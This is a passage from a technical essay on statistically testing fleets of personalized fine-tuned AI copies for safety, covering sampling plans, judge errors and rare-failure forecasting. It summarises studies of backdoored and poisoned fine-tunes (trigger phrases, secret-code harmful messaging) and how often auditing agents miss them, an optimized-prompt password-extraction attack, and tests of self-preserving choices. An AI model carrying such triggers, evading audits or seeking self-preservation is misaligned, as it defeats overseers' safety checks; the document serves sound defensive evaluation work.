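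This provider fixed both stages in advance, unlike the one in the previous section, which kept extending its sample until it liked the result. The 5% risk of accepting a bad batch is split between the stages, about 3% at the first and 2% at the second, so the first sample has to be larger than 2,995.

Double sampling can delay the release. If the first 3,500 tests take all night and the result is unclear, the provider must hold the release and keep the batch frozen for another night. Dodge and Romig found that interruptions and extra handling often made single sampling cheaper overall. They also noticed that people tended to prefer double sampling anyway, because they liked giving a batch a second chance.

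*Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 28596, 2022) applies the two-stage method to financial audits as well as goods. It allows smaller samples when users have good evidence from earlier inspections, and requires its "low" trust level when they have no experience or bad experience. A provider that had just changed its base model would have little basis for using a higher level.

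The standard's plans may be too lenient for safety. In one example, a buyer of screws can tolerate 3% failures and wants 80% confidence. The buyer tests 63 screws, accepts the lot if none fail and rejects it if five or more do. Otherwise the buyer tests another 228 and accepts the lot if no more than eight of the 291 fail. That is 2.7%, so a lot with exactly 3% failures would pass about half the time. The tolerance in this plan is the dividing line between good and bad lots, so a provider that wanted to reject nearly every batch at its limit would need a stricter plan.

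### Which copies belong in the same batch

Dodge and Romig advised against combining products that might differ in quality because of their raw materials or manufacturing conditions. The Department of Defense standard likewise calls for each lot to contain a single type of product, made under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time. ISO 2859-1 covers one producer using one production process, and a producer with several processes has to apply it to each one separately.

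For personalized models, the closest equivalent is a batch of copies that share a base-model version and a training recipe and were updated in the same week. A faulty recipe would affect every copy trained with it, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the base model matters too. It is not known how strongly failures would cluster in a real fleet. Even a carefully formed batch would be less uniform than a box of screws, because each copy has learned from a different person's data.

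A batch can pass even when one group within it has too many unsafe copies. Suppose 4,000 of the 200,000 copies were trained with a faulty recipe that made 1% of them unsafe, and all the others are safe. The whole batch then has 40 unsafe copies, a prevalence of only 0.02%, so the plan that allows two unsafe copies accepts it 87% of the time. But the prevalence in the faulty group is ten times the level the provider wanted to reject. If the provider had tested just 299 copies from that group, it would have had a 95% chance of finding an unsafe one.

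Splitting every batch into small groups would take many tests, though. To protect against 0.1% prevalence in a group of 4,000, the provider must detect the presence of four unsafe copies, which takes about 2,100 tests. Fifty such groups would need about 105,000 tests, covering more than half of all the copies.

A compromise that takes fewer tests is to keep one large batch but sample each group in proportion to its size, as both the Department of Defense and ISO 28596 recommend when a lot has recognizable parts. The provider should record which group each unsafe copy came from. A sample of 6,294 would include about 126 copies from the faulty group, with a 72% chance that at least one was unsafe. The batch would pass with two unsafe copies in the sample, but it would be suspicious if both came from the same one of 50 equal groups, because that would happen only 2% of the time if unsafe copies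 were spread evenly. The provider could test that group further before releasing anything. Extra checks that can only lead to rejection raise the producer's risk but not the consumer's.

The provider can start sampling before the whole batch finishes training. The Department of Defense standard lets inspectors sample during production if they set the lot size beforehand. If they find enough defects to reject the lot, they reject everything produced so far, and the manufacturer must find and correct the cause before starting a new lot. A provider could likewise stop an overnight training run at the third unsafe copy, saving the computing time needed to train the rest.

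### What happens to a rejected batch

ISO 28596 tells buyers and sellers to agree in advance on what to do with rejected lots. A provider should likewise decide in advance what to do with a rejected batch, because a manager facing a delayed launch will be tempted to call the result a fluke.

The fastest response is to roll back, keeping users on their previous versions. At 20 megabytes per adapter, the old versions of 200,000 copies take up only 4 terabytes. Users lose whatever their copies learned in the update, and their old copies are not known to be safe, since each one probably passed only as part of an earlier batch. If the users' own data caused the problem, that data will still be there at the next update.

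Full screening tests every remaining copy and repairs or withdraws the unsafe ones. At ten minutes per copy, the batch would take 3.8 machine-years, or 33 hours on 1,000 machines. Unlike rollback, full screening limits the long-run average prevalence among released copies, however bad the incoming batches are, as long as the provider repairs every unsafe copy it finds. Dodge and Romig called this limit the average outgoing quality limit. For the plan that allows two unsafe copies in 6,294, it is about 0.021%, or 42 copies in 200,000. The average is highest when incoming batches have a prevalence of about 0.036%, because better batches contain fewer unsafe copies and worse batches are more likely to be fully screened.

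The guarantee depends on a test that catches every unsafe copy, as Dodge and Romig assumed. Without full screening, sampling improves the released copies only when some batches are worse than others. If every batch had exactly 100 unsafe copies, the provider would accept 39% of the batches, and those would be almost exactly as bad as the ones it rejected.

Retraining with a corrected recipe deals with the cause but produces a new batch that needs its own sample. The provider must not retest the old batch unchanged, because a batch with 0.1% unsafe copies has a 5% chance of passing one test but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. ISO 28596 allows a rejected lot to be resubmitted only if everyone involved agrees and the buyer is satisfied that the seller has removed or replaced all the defective items.

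Dodge and Romig found that the cost of inspecting rejected lots pushed manufacturers to find the causes of defects. The military standard added a stricter rule for repeated failures. Inspectors switched to tighter plans after two rejections within five consecutive lots. After five rejections under those plans, they stopped accepting lots until the manufacturer corrected the problem. A provider whose batches keep failing probably has a bad training method, and should stop using it instead of screening more batches.

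### Whether any tolerated level is acceptable

An AQL of 0.01% could sound like permission to give 1,000 people unsafe copies in a fleet of 10 million. The US military faced the same complaint. Richter and Lorber (1994), in *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices*, reported that the public thought the Pentagon was willing to accept defective products, and recommended canceling MIL-STD-105. They noted that aircraft manufacturers inspected every item because of their strict safety requirements.

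Dodge and Romig, who invented the method, accepted part of this objection. They wrote that sampling presupposes that a product can have some defects, and that the manufacturer must inspect every piece if the product has to be free of them. In 1941 they added that sampling may be unsuitable for vital characteristics when full inspection is feasible.

One response is to accept a lot only if the sample contains no defects. The sampling plans in the Department of Defense's *DoD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996) follow this rule, according to Quality Digest's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*. The department was still willing to accept lots with roughly 1 to 100 defects per million. The document also encouraged suppliers to prevent defects through better control of production instead of relying on prescribed sampling.

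A provider that sets its acceptance number at zero can still accept a batch containing unsafe copies. If it tested 300 copies and allowed no unsafe ones, it would accept a batch with 200 unsafe copies 74% of the time. If it tested 6,294 and allowed two, it would accept the same batch only 5% of the time, although this rule sounds more lenient. Any sample smaller than the batch can miss some unsafe copies. Users and regulators can see how many could be missed if the provider publishes the RQL and the consumer's risk, but not if it only states that "no unsafe copies were found".

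This is a good reason to state the limit, but it is not evidence that any particular limit is low enough. It also depends on the provider being unable to test everything, which may be untrue for one batch. A company able to train 200,000 copies overnight might well have 1,000 machines to spare for 33 hours of testing. If a narrower test for one severe harm took one minute, those machines could check the whole batch in under four hours. CPSC, the US consumer product safety regulator, once noted that testing every product would seem to give the most assurance, but that cost might be a reason not to require it. For severe harms, a provider that chooses to sample should have to show what full testing would cost.

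A provider could also treat a stated limit as a target and have little reason to improve once its batches reliably passed. The military standard tried to prevent manufacturers from treating the AQL this way by stating that it gave them no right to supply any defective unit. An equivalent rule would require the provider to repair or withdraw every unsafe copy it finds, even when the batch passes.

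The provider can set different limits for different harms using the same sample. It might accept a batch of 200,000 copies if at most two of the 6,294 tested are mildly unsafe, but reject it if even one gives dangerous help with a weapon. If no tested copy gives such help, the 95% upper bound on the rate of copies that do is 0.048%, or about 95 copies in the batch. If that is too many, the provider needs a larger sample, and if even one is too many, it has to test every copy.

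## What a test of one copy can show

The sample sizes so far assume that a test always gives the right result. That is nearly true for a screw, which an inspector can measure. An unsafe copy has no visible defect, so the tester must send it a limited set of prompts, have a judge decide whether each answer is harmful, and infer from those decisions whether the copy is unsafe. The judge is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes.

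A test's *sensitivity*, s, is the probability that it flags an unsafe copy. Its *false positive rate*, f, is the probability that it flags a safe copy. Medical and veterinary papers often give the *specificity*, 1 − f, instead of the false positive rate.

### Prompts, settings and judges

Even with a perfect judge, a test would leave doubt about whether a copy near the threshold is safe. Guo and colleagues' Qwen adapter gave unsafe responses to 9.09% of prompts, or 30 out of 330. If those prompts were a random sample of the harmful requests users might make, this result would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 13%, so the copy could be safe or unsafe under a 10% threshold.

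Suppose the test flags a copy when more than 10% of its 330 answers are unsafe. A copy whose true rate of unsafe answers is 11% would pass about three times in ten, while one with a rate of 20% would almost never pass. The test would also wrongly flag a copy with a true rate of 9% nearly a quarter of the time. Sensitivity therefore depends on how often the unsafe copies give unsafe answers, which nobody appears to have measured in a real fleet.

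Training also introduces chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control the random choices during training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They collected 150 versions, including some from runs on answers that Llama had written itself. They then gave each version the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark and counted how many it fulfilled.

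Fine-tuning on the original datasets made every model more harmful, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests after four passes through Dolly with one seed and 82% with another, even though the data and settings were identical. If a provider retrains a copy on the same user's data, the old test result may therefore no longer apply.

The measured rate also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. At 0.7, the same model can respond to the same request in opposite ways. One fine-tuned Llama model answered a request for an insult aimed at Asian students with a reprimand on one run and an insult on another. When Fraser and colleagues ran the benchmark five times on a single model, the scores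 generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. They recommend testing at all the settings available to users.

Other settings can matter as much. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models with and without the "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Turning this mode on doesn't change the weights, but it raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion weights, and only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the model with 8 billion.

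The judge adds its own errors. The one that Fraser and colleagues used had scored 0.81 on Cohen's kappa for agreement with human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It also measured whether a model fulfilled a request, not how much harm the answer could do. When a prompt asked for insults to use on a relative, the judge counted both one model's harmless remark about the economy and another model's string of abuse as fulfilling the request.

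Fine-tuning can also make a copy harder to judge. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models then responded to harmful requests with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. A personalized copy that had learned to give very short answers could cause the same error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that Llama Guard and the SORRY-Bench judge could lead to different conclusions about the same models, so a provider that changes its judge should not compare the new unsafe rates directly with the old ones.

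### How often audits detect harmful fine-tuning

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, studied services that let customers fine-tune a provider's model, and measured both detection and false alarms. Their auditing agent, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, investigated one fine-tuned model at a time and scored its risk from 0 to 10. Depending on the experiment, the agent could read the training data, question the original and fine-tuned models, run the 330 prompts of the HEx-PHI benchmark, or write code.

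They tested the agent on eight GPT models fine-tuned with known attacks and five fine-tuned on benign data. Two attacks trained a model to comply with harmful requests when given a particular system prompt. Two taught it to read and write harmful messages in a secret code. The other four attacks each used different training data: insecure code, insecure code that appeared only after a trigger phrase, number sequences written by a misaligned model, and a mostly harmless dataset with 1% adversarial examples.

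For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful-model audits that led to detection at score thresholds allowing a false positive rate of 0% or 1%.

| Tools available to the agent | Detected with no false positives | Detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
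| Questioning the models only | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Training data, questioning, and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits with training data and questioning, reviewed by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The benchmark alone missed so many attacks because several of the models misbehaved only when a prompt contained the right code or trigger. The agent could sometimes learn the code by reading the training data, then use it to question the model.

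The 1% false positive rate is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. If the audits had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 4.7%. But they covered only five benign models, 20 times each, so they give little evidence of how the agent would score a sixth. The detection rate also depended heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold enough to eliminate the one false alarm would have cut detection with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%.

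The benign models may also not all have been safe. One was trained on Alpaca, the dataset that made Llama unsafe in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Another, trained on Kashmiri text, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Egler and colleagues counted high scores for such models as false positives because they were looking for deliberate attacks. A provider looking for unsafe copies would count those scores as correct if the model's harmful behavior exceeded the provider's threshold. Because the study looked for deliberate attacks, the 56.2% may also not apply to copies that became unsafe by accident.

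An audit that relied only on the training data and on questioning the model cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. For a personalized copy, the training data could be the user's private documents. A provider that had promised not to inspect them could not use one of the auditing agent's most useful tools.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a newer method with similar detection rates, which identifies the task on which a model misbehaves after someone has poisoned its training data. It named the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models, and flagged one of nine clean Qwen models. It did better on Llama models whose weights were all trained and in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time. It identified 15 of these 16 models and flagged none of 18 clean ones. With only 18 clean models tested,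 the false positive rate could still be as high as 15%.

### How missed copies affect the sample size

Suppose for the moment that the test never flags a safe copy. It will flag a randomly chosen copy only if the copy is unsafe, which has probability p, and the test catches it, which has probability s. The zero-failure formula therefore needs only one change, with ps in place of p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps) ≈ 3/(ps)

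To bound the share of unsafe copies at 0.01%, a perfect test requires 30,000 clean results. A test with 56.2% sensitivity requires about 53,300, and one with 19.4% sensitivity requires about 154,400.

Veterinarians use the same calculation to show that a disease is absent or very rare. They choose a *design prevalence*, the lowest prevalence that the survey should reliably detect, and work out how many animals or herds to test. *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998) states that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. A later Swedish survey of *Salmonella* in sheep, described in *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae*, allowed for a sensitivity of 95% per herd, so it needed 315 herds to detect a prevalence of 1%, instead of the 299 needed with a perfect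 test.

The sensitivity may be uncertain. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* recommends testing 106 herds to detect a cattle disease at a prevalence of 3.5%, assuming a sensitivity of 80%. Laboratory experiments had found a sensitivity of 83%, but a preliminary field study in Bulgaria found only 59%, and later field trials found 75–80%. If the sensitivity were 59%, a survey of 106 herds would miss the disease 11% of the time instead of 5%, and keeping the miss rate at 5% would require testing 144 herds.

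A provider has to estimate sensitivity from unsafe copies that it has found or made, and these may be easier to detect than the rest. If it assumes a sensitivity of 56.2% when the true figure is 30%, its 53,300 clean tests support a bound of 0.019%, or about 1,900 copies, instead of 1,000. A provider without a good estimate can still report a bound on the fraction of copies that would fail its test, which is 0.0056% after 53,300 clean results.

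### Why false positives hide a low prevalence

When a test can also flag safe copies, the share of copies it flags is not the prevalence. Let q be the share flagged. Unsafe copies contribute ps to it, and safe copies contribute (1 − p)f:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Rearranging gives p(s − f) = q − f, and so

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. It subtracts the flags that safe copies would produce and scales up the rest to allow for missed unsafe copies. The formula fails if s and f are equal, because the test then flags the same share of copies whatever the prevalence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close.

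The correction can work well for judging the answers of a single model, where the rate to be measured is often large. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, this judge will accept 60% of all its answers, and the formula turns that back into 50%. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 human-labeled answers are enough to narrow the confidence interval to 10 percentage points. That precision could distinguish a copy that complies with 45% of harmful requests from one that complies with 5%, but it is far too coarse for estimating how many copies in a fleet are unsafe.

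*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an HIV example in which the correction is barely informative. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant people, or 5.3%. In a separate study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from measuring the false positive rate on only 32 people.

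The formula for the variance shows why. If the provider tests n copies from the fleet, and has measured s on m copies known to be unsafe and f on r copies known to be safe, the variance of the corrected prevalence is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/r] / (s − f)²

When p is tiny, multiplying by p² makes the term for uncertainty in the sensitivity almost zero, but the term for the false positive rate barely shrinks.

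Suppose that 0.01% of the fleet is unsafe and the provider audits 30,000 copies, using a test with a sensitivity of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%. It can expect to flag about 300 safe copies and fewer than two unsafe ones. Even if it knew the false positive rate exactly, the number of safe copies flagged would typically vary by about 17 between samples, so the provider could not tell from the total whether any unsafe copies had been flagged.

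The provider would not know the false-positive rate exactly. If it had measured a rate of 1% from 100 independent audits of safe copies, the standard error would also be about one percentage point. The correction divides this error by s − f, or 0.552, so the error in the estimated prevalence would be about 1.8 percentage points, or 180,000 copies in a fleet with 1,000 unsafe ones. With the benchmark alone, s − f is 0.184, and the error would be three times as large.

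Much smaller mistakes matter too. If the true false positive rate were 1.1% and the provider assumed 1%, it would estimate about 19,000 unsafe copies instead of 1,000. If the true rate were 0.9%, the estimate would be negative. To reduce the standard error to 0.01%, which is still as large as the prevalence, the provider would have to measure the false positive rate on about 3.2 million known-safe copies. Those copies would also have to resemble the fleet, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's errors depend on how a model was fine-tuned.

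One alternative is to allow a set number of positives, as an acceptance number does. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that sets this number from the test's sensitivity and false positive rate. In an example from *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a survey of 500 subjects for tapeworm infection must have fewer than 15 positives to support the conclusion that prevalence is below 1%. If the surveyors overestimate the false positive rate, they will allow too many positives and may wrongly declare a region free of disease.

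This approach is impractical for a fleet of 10 million copies with so few unsafe ones. Even if the provider knew that the false positive rate was exactly 1%, it would need about 35 million audits to distinguish a fleet with 0.01% unsafe copies from one with none, if it wanted at most a 5% risk of error either way.

### Confirming each positive

Surveyors of very rare diseases usually avoid the correction by following up every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that they can then treat the false positive rate as zero, but warns that this assumption may not be reasonable if the disease is common or if nobody does confirmatory tests.

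The plan has to include the follow-up. *Assessment of the control measures for category A diseases*, which covers a lung disease of cattle, quotes rules under which surveyors should anticipate false positives and, where possible, calculate their number in advance. The rules call for supplementary tests, clinical investigation and post-mortem examination, including in other herds that might be linked to the case. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* also requires surveyors to specify the sensitivity and specificity of their tests and document how they estimated them.

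A provider could do the same. With a sensitivity of 56.2%, it would audit 53,300 copies to bound prevalence at 0.01%, and it could expect about 530 false alarms if the false positive rate were 1%. For each flagged copy, investigators could read the answers that triggered the flag and test the copy again with a large set of new prompts. If they found that every flag was a false alarm, the provider could report the bound without knowing the false positive rate precisely, because an error in that rate would change the amount of work but not the bound.

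The investigation must be better than the original audit. If errors were independent, requiring both of two audits to flag a copy would reduce the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01%, and the sensitivity from 56.2% to 31.6%. But an auditor can make the same error each time it tests a copy. Egler and colleagues' agent tended to give high risk scores to a model trained on benign data about proteins and disease, because it misclassified the data as false medical information. More audits by the same agent would probably not correct that error.

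Investigators can also wrongly clear an unsafe copy, which lowers the sensitivity of the whole process. If they recognize 80% of the unsafe copies that the audit flags, the combined sensitivity is 45%, and the provider needs about 66,600 clean results instead of 53,300. Investigators may be tempted to clear doubtful cases, so the provider should write down what counts as confirmation before testing starts.

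### Dividing the budget between copies and prompts

A provider with a fixed budget can test many copies with a few prompts each, or fewer copies more thoroughly. The best balance depends on how often an unsafe copy misbehaves and how much of the budget loading a copy uses.

Suppose an unsafe copy misbehaves on a fraction h of prompts, and the judge makes no mistakes. The chance that k independent prompts reveal it is

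s = 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ

If loading a copy costs as much as L prompts, testing it costs L + k in total. A budget of B therefore covers B/(L + k) copies, and the expected number of unsafe copies found is

B × p × [1 − (1 − h)ᵏ] / (L + k)

The best k maximizes the last fraction and does not depend on the budget or the prevalence. If h is 1% and loading a copy uses as much of the budget as 50 prompts, the best k is about 86 prompts per copy. The table shows the budget, in millions of prompts, that a provider would need to bound prevalence at 0.01% with different values of k.

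| Prompts per copy | Chance of catching an unsafe copy | Copies needed | Cost if loading equals 50 prompts | Cost if loading is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.0 million | 152.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 313,000 | 18.8 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 75,800 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 86 | 57.9% | 51,800 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 150 | 77.9% | 38,500 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| 440 | 98.8% | 30,300 | 14.9 | 13.3 |

Testing each copy with anywhere from 50 to 150 prompts keeps the cost within 10% of the minimum, so the provider does not need to find the exact optimum. Running all 440 SORRY-Bench prompts on each copy would catch nearly every unsafe copy in the sample, but it would cost more than twice as much as running 86, and most of the extra prompts would go to safe copies.

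If loading a copy takes no resources, the plan with the fewest prompts sends one to each of 3 million copies. A second prompt to the same copy is slightly less useful than a first prompt to another, because it adds nothing if the first has already revealed the problem. A plan with ten prompts per copy needs only 5% more prompts in total and involves far fewer copies, so it may be easier to run.

Veterinarians face the same choice between testing more herds and testing more animals in each. Kopacka's *FFD*, a guide to software for planning disease surveys, gives an example with 15,000 herds. The survey must detect a disease that affects 0.2% of herds and 20% of the animals in each affected herd. Testing at most seven animals per herd gives at least a 70% chance of detecting an infected herd, and the survey then needs 2,036 herds. According to Kopacka, planners can choose this chance of detection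 on economic grounds, because testing more herds can make up for a lower chance in each. Ausvet's online calculator, *2-Stage surveys for demonstration of freedom*, finds the cheapest combination of herds and animals per herd.

The value of h is harder to choose, because some unsafe copies will misbehave more often than others. With the same loading cost, the best number of prompts per copy is about 20 if h is 10%, and about 300 if it is 0.1%. If the provider tests 51,800 copies with 86 prompts each and the unsafe ones misbehave on only 0.1% of prompts, it will miss all of them 65% of the time. The cautious choice is to set h equal to the threshold in the definition of an unsafe copy, since every unsafe copy misbehaves more often than that.

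The prompts also need to be varied. Suppose harmful requests fall into 100 equally common topics, and an unsafe copy misbehaves on every prompt about one topic and on no others. Its overall rate is still 1%. A provider that uses 86 prompts, each on a different topic, has an 86% chance of catching this copy, but only a 10% chance if the 86 prompts cover just ten topics.

Correlated answers also make the estimate of a copy's unsafe rate less precise. For clustered samples, Stevenson gives a correction called the *design effect*, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of 44 categories. If the correlation within a category were 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8, and the 440 prompts would give about as much information as 157 independent ones.

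More prompts also give the judge more chances to flag a safe copy. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and a single flagged answer is enough to flag a copy, a test with 86 prompts will flag 58% of safe copies. Among the 51,800 copies in the plan, that is about 30,000 false alarms. Flagging fewer than 1% of safe copies would require an error rate of about 0.01% per answer. A provider could approach this rate by having a more accurate judge recheck only the flagged answers, about 45,000 out of 4.5 million, and sending the copies that still look unsafe to human investigators.

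## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

If a copy gives 10,000 harmless responses to a request, the rule of three puts its rate of harmful responses to that request below 0.03%. The true rate could still be 0.02% or one in a billion. Over a billion such requests, the first rate would produce about 200,000 harmful responses and the second about one.

Two methods can narrow this range without billions of tests. Extrapolation measures how close each test came to a failure and projects the trend to a larger number of tests. Importance sampling makes failures more frequent, then corrects the count for the increase. Researchers have used both methods on the prompts or outputs of a single model, but apparently never across a fleet of copies.

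### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict failures among 100,000 prompts from a test of 1,000 prompts that produced none. They used each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's response to that prompt shows a particular behavior. Even when neither of two prompts produces the behavior in a single response, their elicitation probabilities can show that one was much more likely to produce it.

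To measure it cheaply, they usually picked one specific harmful answer and calculated how likely the model was to write it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so this takes one pass through the model and no repeated sampling. They then converted each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53, and 50% has a score of 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so a straight line through the scores can never predict a probability above 100%.

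Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assumed that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

and fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 prompts, the highest score stands for the worst prompt in 1,000 and the tenth highest for the worst in 100. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the forecast score of the worst prompt in n:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

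The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever distribution they came from. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a nearly straight line.

Suppose the fitted line gives a score of −2.2 for the worst prompt in 100 and −1.9 for the worst in 1,000. The score then rises by 0.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

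| Worst prompt in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.2 | 0.012% | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.9 | 0.12% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.6 | 0.7% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.3 | 2.5% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |

No prompt in this test had much more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing the behavior, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to have about a 1-in-40 chance.

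The same line gives the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, which Jones and colleagues call the *behavior frequency*. It can also give the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets a single response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause one, because many small probabilities add up.

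### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared its forecast with the actual worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

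The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the fiftyfold error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold.

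The direction of the error also matters for safety. The straight-line method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time. The straight-line method's advantage was larger for behavior frequency, where it was off by about a factor of six on average and the bell curve by a factor of several thousand.

Real users could get the same dangerous information in many different wordings, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities in this test were high enough to measure by sampling.

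Another experiment comes closer to personalization because it varies the system prompt, the standing instructions that companies often use to adapt a model to a role such as medical assistant or sales agent. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts with different roles and personalities, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was under each one to choose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average, or 14 points when no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one. Multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does in open-ended work.

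In all the experiments, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, and the forecasts extended no more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. The method would not account for users who changed their requests after learning how the model responded.

### Why the forecast is usually too high and sometimes far too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) breaks the forecast error into parts, one of which pushes the forecast upward even when the true tail is straight. The method fits a line for rarity as a function of score, then uses that line to find the score at a given rarity. Random scatter in the ten scores flattens the line, so it reaches any given rarity at a higher score.

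When the method uses ten scores to forecast for 100 times as many prompts as were tested, this part averages about 1.5 times the rise in score when the number of prompts grows by a factor of e (2.718). In the worked example that is 0.2 points of score, so the method would forecast 2.5% for the worst of 100,000 prompts when the typical true figure was 1.1%. This helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high about two-thirds of the time. For a safety test, forecasting too high is better than forecasting too low.

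The shape of the tail can add to the error or offset it. The forecast overshoots the true value by more if high scores become rare faster than the line predicts, and by less if they become rare more slowly, in which case it may even fall below the true value. Schwarzer and Niekum measured properties such as response length and toxicity in real conversations from the WildChat collection. The tails differed so much between properties, and between sample sizes, that no single correction would have suited them all.

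The dangerous error occurs when a small group of prompts is much worse than the rest and the test set contains none of them. If the group makes up a fraction ε of all prompts, the chance that a test of m prompts misses it and a deployment of N prompts includes it is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

If a group makes up 0.01% of prompts, there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 prompts will include none from the group while a deployment of 100,000 will include at least one. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the ordinary prompts, and its forecast is too low by however much the rare group's failure rates exceed theirs.

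Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was told to keep a password secret. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, and a few were strings of text that an algorithm had optimized to make the model reveal it. In one illustrative case, the line predicted a 35% chance of success for the worst prompt, but the actual chance was 93%. Shifting or rescaling the line cannot reliably fix such an error, because a test set without the rare group contains no information about it.

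To remedy this, they fine-tuned the model itself until its failures followed a predictable tail. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the small model, but only 1.4-fold in a version with eight billion weights. The training data included optimized prompts of the same kind, so the result does not show that the remedy works for types of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Making failures frequent and correcting the count

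Importance sampling estimates the failure rate from observed failures, without projecting beyond the data. The tester draws responses from a different model that fails often, called the *proposal*, and weights each failure to reflect how much rarer it is in the model under test.

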